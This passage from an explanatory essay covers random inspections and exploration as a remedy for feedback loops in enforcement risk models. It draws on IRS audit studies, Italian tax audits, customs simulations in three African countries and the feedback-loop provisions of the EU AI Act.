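This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator again. It is right on average, however bad the model's scores are, because each premises contributes y/p with probability p and nothing otherwise, which averages to y. The lottery also guarantees the two conditions for learning from checked cases, so the agency no longer has to assume that its files include everything its inspectors acted on. But inspectors have to visit the premises that were drawn, because if they replace some with others they find more suspicious, the true probabilities are unknown again.

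The disadvantage is noise. If each premises has its own independent draw, the variance of the estimate is

(1/N²) × the sum of y²(1 − p)/p over all premises.

A violator who is certain to be visited adds nothing to this sum, one with a 1/2 chance of a visit adds 1, and one with a 1/96 chance adds 95. If there are 96 violators outside the top 80, the typical error is 4.8 percentage points, which is large relative to an estimate of 6.4%.

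Very small probabilities make this much worse. Suppose that, to spare the safest-looking half of the 1,920 premises, the agency gives each of those 960 a 1/960 chance of a random visit and each of the others a 19/960 chance. It still makes 20 random visits on average. If the 96 violators are split evenly between the halves, the typical error rises to 11 percentage points. In most years inspectors would find no violations in the safest-looking half, and the estimate would be too low. In a year when they found one there, it would count as 960 violations and add 48 percentage points to the estimated rate. An agency can prevent this by setting a minimum chance of inspection for every premises.

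Random selection doesn't make the labels accurate, so on random visits the agency should also hide the score, and preferably the reason for the visit, from the inspector.

### Random audits at the US tax authority

For its random audits, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) divides taxpayers into classes by income and the tax credits they claim, draws returns at random within each class, and weights the results to represent the country. Auditors check these returns almost line by line, while targeted audits cover specific issues.

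The IRS also selects some of its targeted audits with a risk score called the Discriminant Function, which is trained only on random audits, according to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*. The score therefore can't affect which labels it is later trained on. But this excludes a lot of data from targeted audits, and random audits are expensive. Their number has been falling, and the IRS is under pressure to reduce it further.

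The paper proposes using a single set of audits both to recover tax and to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay. A model predicts how much an audit of each return would recover. The method converts each prediction r into a weight such as e^(αr), where α is a number the agency chooses, and groups returns with similar weights. It then draws a group with probability proportional to its average weight and picks a return from that group at random. The agency can also set aside a few audits for the returns with the highest predictions.

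The setting α controls how strongly the method favours risky returns. Suppose two groups of equal size have predictions of 1 and 3, in thousands of dollars. With α = 0.1, a return in the second group is about 1.2 times as likely to be audited as one in the first, and with α = 1 it is 7.4 times as likely. Every return has a known chance of selection, so the inverse-probability estimate works at any setting. The agency can set a minimum chance for each group to avoid very small probabilities.

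The paper tested this on the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014. In each simulated year, a method chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns and estimated the average tax adjustment for the full set. The table shows the results over 20 runs.

| Method | Tax recovered | Bias of the estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate | Audits that changed under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits only | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53% |
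| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 37% |
| Highest predictions plus 10% random, estimate from the model | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38% |
| The same audits, estimate from the random ones alone | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38% |
| New method, set for revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 38% |
| New method, set for less noise | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38% |

The new method recovered more than three times as much tax as random audits, and its estimates had almost no bias, but they were noisy. Combining bias and standard deviation gives a typical error of about 25% to 31% for the new method, 19% for auditing only the highest predictions, and 10% for adding random audits and estimating from the model. For a single year's figure, the biased estimate in the third row would usually be closest. The paper argues, however, that estimates that aren't guaranteed to be unbiased are unacceptable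 for many public uses.

Unbiased estimates are more useful over several years because their errors tend to cancel, while a bias remains. A bias can also change as the model changes, and an agency cannot measure it without random audits. An agency that wants to know whether its own choices distort its view of taxpayers therefore has good reason to accept some noise in its estimates.

Exploration, meaning audits done partly to gather information, brought in no extra tax in this study. Auditing only the taxpayers with the highest predictions recovered the most, though the confidence intervals of all the methods except fully random audits overlap. The paper suggests that the mix of taxpayers changed enough from year to year to provide some exploration anyway, but warns that this may not be enough in a larger population. All the methods also began with two years of fully random audits, so an agency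 that has only done targeted audits would start with much worse data.

### Testing other selection rules with random audits

Random audits can also show what would happen under a selection rule that nobody has used. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) used nearly 72,000 random audits to investigate why the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often. The IRS doesn't collect data on race, so they inferred it from names and neighbourhoods, which gives ranges instead of exact figures. They estimate that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, a gap of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points when the overall audit rate is 0.54%.

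Much of the gap arises among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. The IRS audits Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants. The difference remains when Elzayn and colleagues compare claimants who underreported similar amounts of tax.

Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to simulate different rules for choosing which of these claimants to audit. Rules that targeted overclaimed credits, the stated aim of the IRS's main audit programme for this group, selected Black claimants more often than others. A rule that targeted the largest amounts of underreported tax of any kind selected them less often than others. The largest amounts came from people who underreported business income, and these people were disproportionately not Black. Targeting these larger amounts would uncover more unpaid tax, but each audit would cost more.

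The choice of what to predict therefore explains much of the disparity, even without a feedback loop. More random audits would not have fixed this if the IRS had used them only to predict overclaimed credits more accurately.

### Improving Italian audits without a lottery

Many agencies have no random sample. In *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues (2022) argue that Italy could improve its tax audits considerably without one. They used 19 million returns from sole proprietors and trained a model on past audits to predict how much evasion an audit would detect. The Italian Revenue Agency audits about 3% of sole proprietors' returns.

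They first asked what would happen if the agency dropped the 10% of audits with the lowest predictions. It would lose less than 3% of the evasion it detected. This result requires no assumptions about unaudited taxpayers, because the agency had audited all of these returns and knew the outcomes. The gains from auditing somebody else instead are less certain:

| Replacement for the worst 10% of audits | Evasion detected | Tax recovered |
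|---|---|---|
| Best returns among those audited four or five years after filing | +38% | +29% |
| Best returns among all unaudited ones, using predicted results | +83% | +65% |
| Average returns among those audited four or five years after filing | +6.7% | +7.6% |

The approach in the first row is possible because the agency has five years to audit a return, and the return stays the same during that time. A return audited in the fifth year could therefore have been audited in the first, and its result is known. Battaglini and colleagues must assume that returns audited late are representative of those the agency passed over. They argue that officials would not deliberately delay a promising case, since the business might go bankrupt in the meantime, and they show that late audits detect about as much evasion as earlier ones.

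This evidence shows that returns audited late resemble other audited returns, but not that they resemble returns nobody audited. Officials may have picked a return in its fifth year because of a tip-off in its fourth. The agency also can't know in the first year which returns it will audit in the fifth, so it would have to choose from all the unaudited ones. The second row covers that policy, but it uses the model's predictions in place of real results. If officials tend to choose returns for reasons that aren't on file, as with the inspector who noticed filthy windows, these predictions are probably too high.

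The estimate in the third row relies on a weaker assumption, that a few extra audits would detect about as much evasion as the average audit. The agency could gain even if they detected much less. The worst tenth of audits detects less than 3% of the evasion, so replacing them would help if the new audits detected about 30% as much as an average audit. The case for replacing the worst audits is therefore strong even without randomisation. Auditing a random sample of never-audited returns would directly test whether the gain could be as high as 83%.

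### Customs inspections in three countries

Researchers testing exploration strategies usually lack the same labels as the agency. *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem by using data from three African countries that had inspected nearly every import. The researchers could therefore look up whether the shipments chosen by a simulated strategy were fraudulent and how much extra duty was owed.

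Each simulation began with a month of records and an inspection rate of 100%, which then fell by 10 percentage points a week to 10% and stayed there. Every week, the model selected shipments for inspection and was retrained on the results. One strategy inspected only the shipments most likely to be fraudulent. Another used 90% of its inspections this way and chose the remaining 10% at random. The last two columns show revenue as a share of the maximum possible with the same number of inspections, averaged over 13 weeks.

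| Country | Shipments | Fraud rate | Likely fraud only | With 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.42 million, 2013–2016 | 1.6% | 59.6% | 61.5% |
| N | 1.93 million, 2013–2017 | 4.1% | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| T | 4.17 million, 2015–2019 | 8.2% | 15.6% | 56.7% |

Exploration made a large difference in country T and hardly any in the other two. More elaborate methods that chose uncertain and varied shipments reached at most 57.7% in country T, so random selection gave nearly all the benefit. On a year of artificial data, every form of exploration slightly lowered revenue.

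In country T, trade patterns had changed; for example, a different country had become the main source of one type of goods by 2017. The strategy that selected only likely fraud kept choosing importers already in its data, and inspected about 411,000 shipments from only 1,392 importers. With exploration, the 10% of inspections used for learning covered 8,744 importers. Among shipments that only the first strategy chose, 5.9% were fraudulent, which is below the country's average and therefore worse than expected from random selection.

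In the simulation, one importer brought in 59 shipments, eight of them fraudulent, without being inspected. An exploratory inspection then uncovered a fraud, and the updated model detected later ones. Kim and colleagues found 1,652 importers with a similar pattern, only 74 of which were inspected under the strategy without exploration.

The change in trade came from outside the model, but the feedback loop stopped the model from learning about it. Exploration loses little in a stable country and gains a lot in a changing one. The best share of exploratory inspections is hard to know in advance. It was 1% in country M and 30% in country T. The simulations replayed old shipments, so traders could not respond to the inspections. They also used a 10% inspection rate, which is higher than the 1% to 5% that Kim and colleagues give as typical.

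### Lost findings and innocent people

Suppose the 20 premises next on the agency's list have a 30% violation rate. If the agency inspected 20 random premises instead, it would find about one violation a year rather than six. It may recover this loss later if its model improves, as in country T, but the IRS simulations show that this isn't guaranteed.

Random checks also burden more people who have done nothing wrong. In the IRS simulations, 53% of random audits led to practically no change, compared with about 38% of targeted ones. Audits can harm low-income taxpayers, because the IRS usually freezes their refunds during the audit.

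But random audits affect few taxpayers, about 15,000 of 148 million returns each year, or roughly one in 10,000. Elzayn and colleagues report that they made up only about 2% of the audits for tax year 2014. Targeted audits also burden innocent people, and if the model overestimates the risk for some group, they burden that same group every year. For tax returns and restaurant kitchens, a small random sample seems easy to justify.

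Random police stops and searches are much harder to justify. A lottery would take the choice away from individual officers and provide the data missing from New York's stop records, which cover only people whom officers found suspicious. But it would require searching very large numbers of innocent people. If 1% of people carry a weapon, estimating that rate to within a typical error of 0.2 percentage points takes about 2,500 searches, nearly all of them of unarmed people. Comparing two groups takes at least twice as many. A lottery among people on the street would also select mostly those who spend more time there.

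Random stops also face legal obstacles. In *Delaware v. Prouse* (1979), the US Supreme Court ruled that police may not stop drivers at random to check their papers without suspicion, though it left open the possibility of roadblocks that stop everyone. Overall, the case against random street searches seems stronger than the case for them, especially since surveys can supply part of the information.

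With bail, exploration means randomly releasing some defendants whom a judge would otherwise jail. This frees many people who would have come to court and committed no crime. However, any new victims would be harmed without having agreed to the risk, and two defendants with identical files would be treated differently by chance.

Where courts assign cases to judges at random, the contraction method described earlier can use that randomness without releasing any additional defendants. If a court wanted to experiment, randomly releasing some defendants close to the usual cut-off would be easier to justify than choosing them from everyone in jail.

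### Less intrusive substitutes

An inspectorate can also limit its lottery to cases near the threshold. Suppose it visits the top 80 premises and draws the other 20 from the next 60, so that each of those 60 has a one-in-three chance. It loses little, because these premises have similar scores. It gets valid labels where small changes in the ranking affect who is visited, and can use them to compare hit rates between groups at the margin. But it learns nothing about the other 1,860 premises. A moderately underrated kind of business might get into the lottery, but the bakeries with a score of 4% would not.

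A victim survey can reveal offences that nobody reported, without any stops or searches. Suppose a survey suggests that two districts each had 500 burglaries, while the police recorded 300 in the first and 200 in the second. Weighting the records by 1.67 in the first district and 2.5 in the second would make them match the survey. The police would have to repeat the survey regularly, and surveys are little use for offences without a victim who could describe them, such as drug possession.

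Unprompted reports from the public cost even less to collect. A police force can mark which records came from residents and which from officers on patrol, then train only on the residents' reports or give them more weight. This limits the feedback, as in the urn model, but does not reduce the bias from unequal reporting. Reports and surveys work better together because surveys can measure how unequal the reporting is.

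### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into use. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs, and must take appropriate measures to deal with any such loops. The article doesn't require random inspections or any other particular method.

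This clearly applies to a high-risk model that updates itself during use, but less clearly to one that stays fixed all year until staff retrain it in December. Article 10(2)(f) may cover the second case. As adopted, it requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for possible bias, especially where outputs influence later inputs.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. A human making the final decision does not change this, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The consultation draft, published in May, would classify enforcement uses as follows:

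| Use | Classification in the draft |
|---|---|
| Predicting whether a detained or convicted person will reoffend | High-risk |
| Profiling people to identify suspects | High-risk |
| Predicting where and when burglaries will happen | Outside the law-enforcement list, if not linked to identifiable people |
| Giving neighbourhoods a crime score | Outside the law-enforcement list, if no individuals are profiled |
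| Tax and customs checks that are not punitive | Outside the law-enforcement list |
| Tax or customs systems that also detect crimes | High-risk if they match a listed use |

On this reading, the feedback-loop provision normally doesn't cover place-based policing systems like PredPol, although much of the research on runaway feedback loops is about such systems. A place-based system could still be high-risk for another reason, such as recognising emotions. Models that rank restaurants for hygiene inspections don't appear to match any of the Act's listed uses either. Credit scoring of individuals and decisions on eligibility for public benefits are on the list, so the provision could apply to some of the lending and welfare models discussed earlier.

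As of December 2026, neither article is binding. The rules for these high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. The law also gives more developers and users of AI systems a legal basis for processing sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An agency might need such data to check whether its random inspections reveal different errors for different groups.

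Systems already in use before 2 December 2027 come under the rules only if their design changes significantly on or after that date. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Until then, a police force could keep using an existing offender-scoring model without meeting the feedback-loop requirement, as long as it made no significant design change. The amended text does not specify whether retraining the model on another year of records would count as a significant design change.
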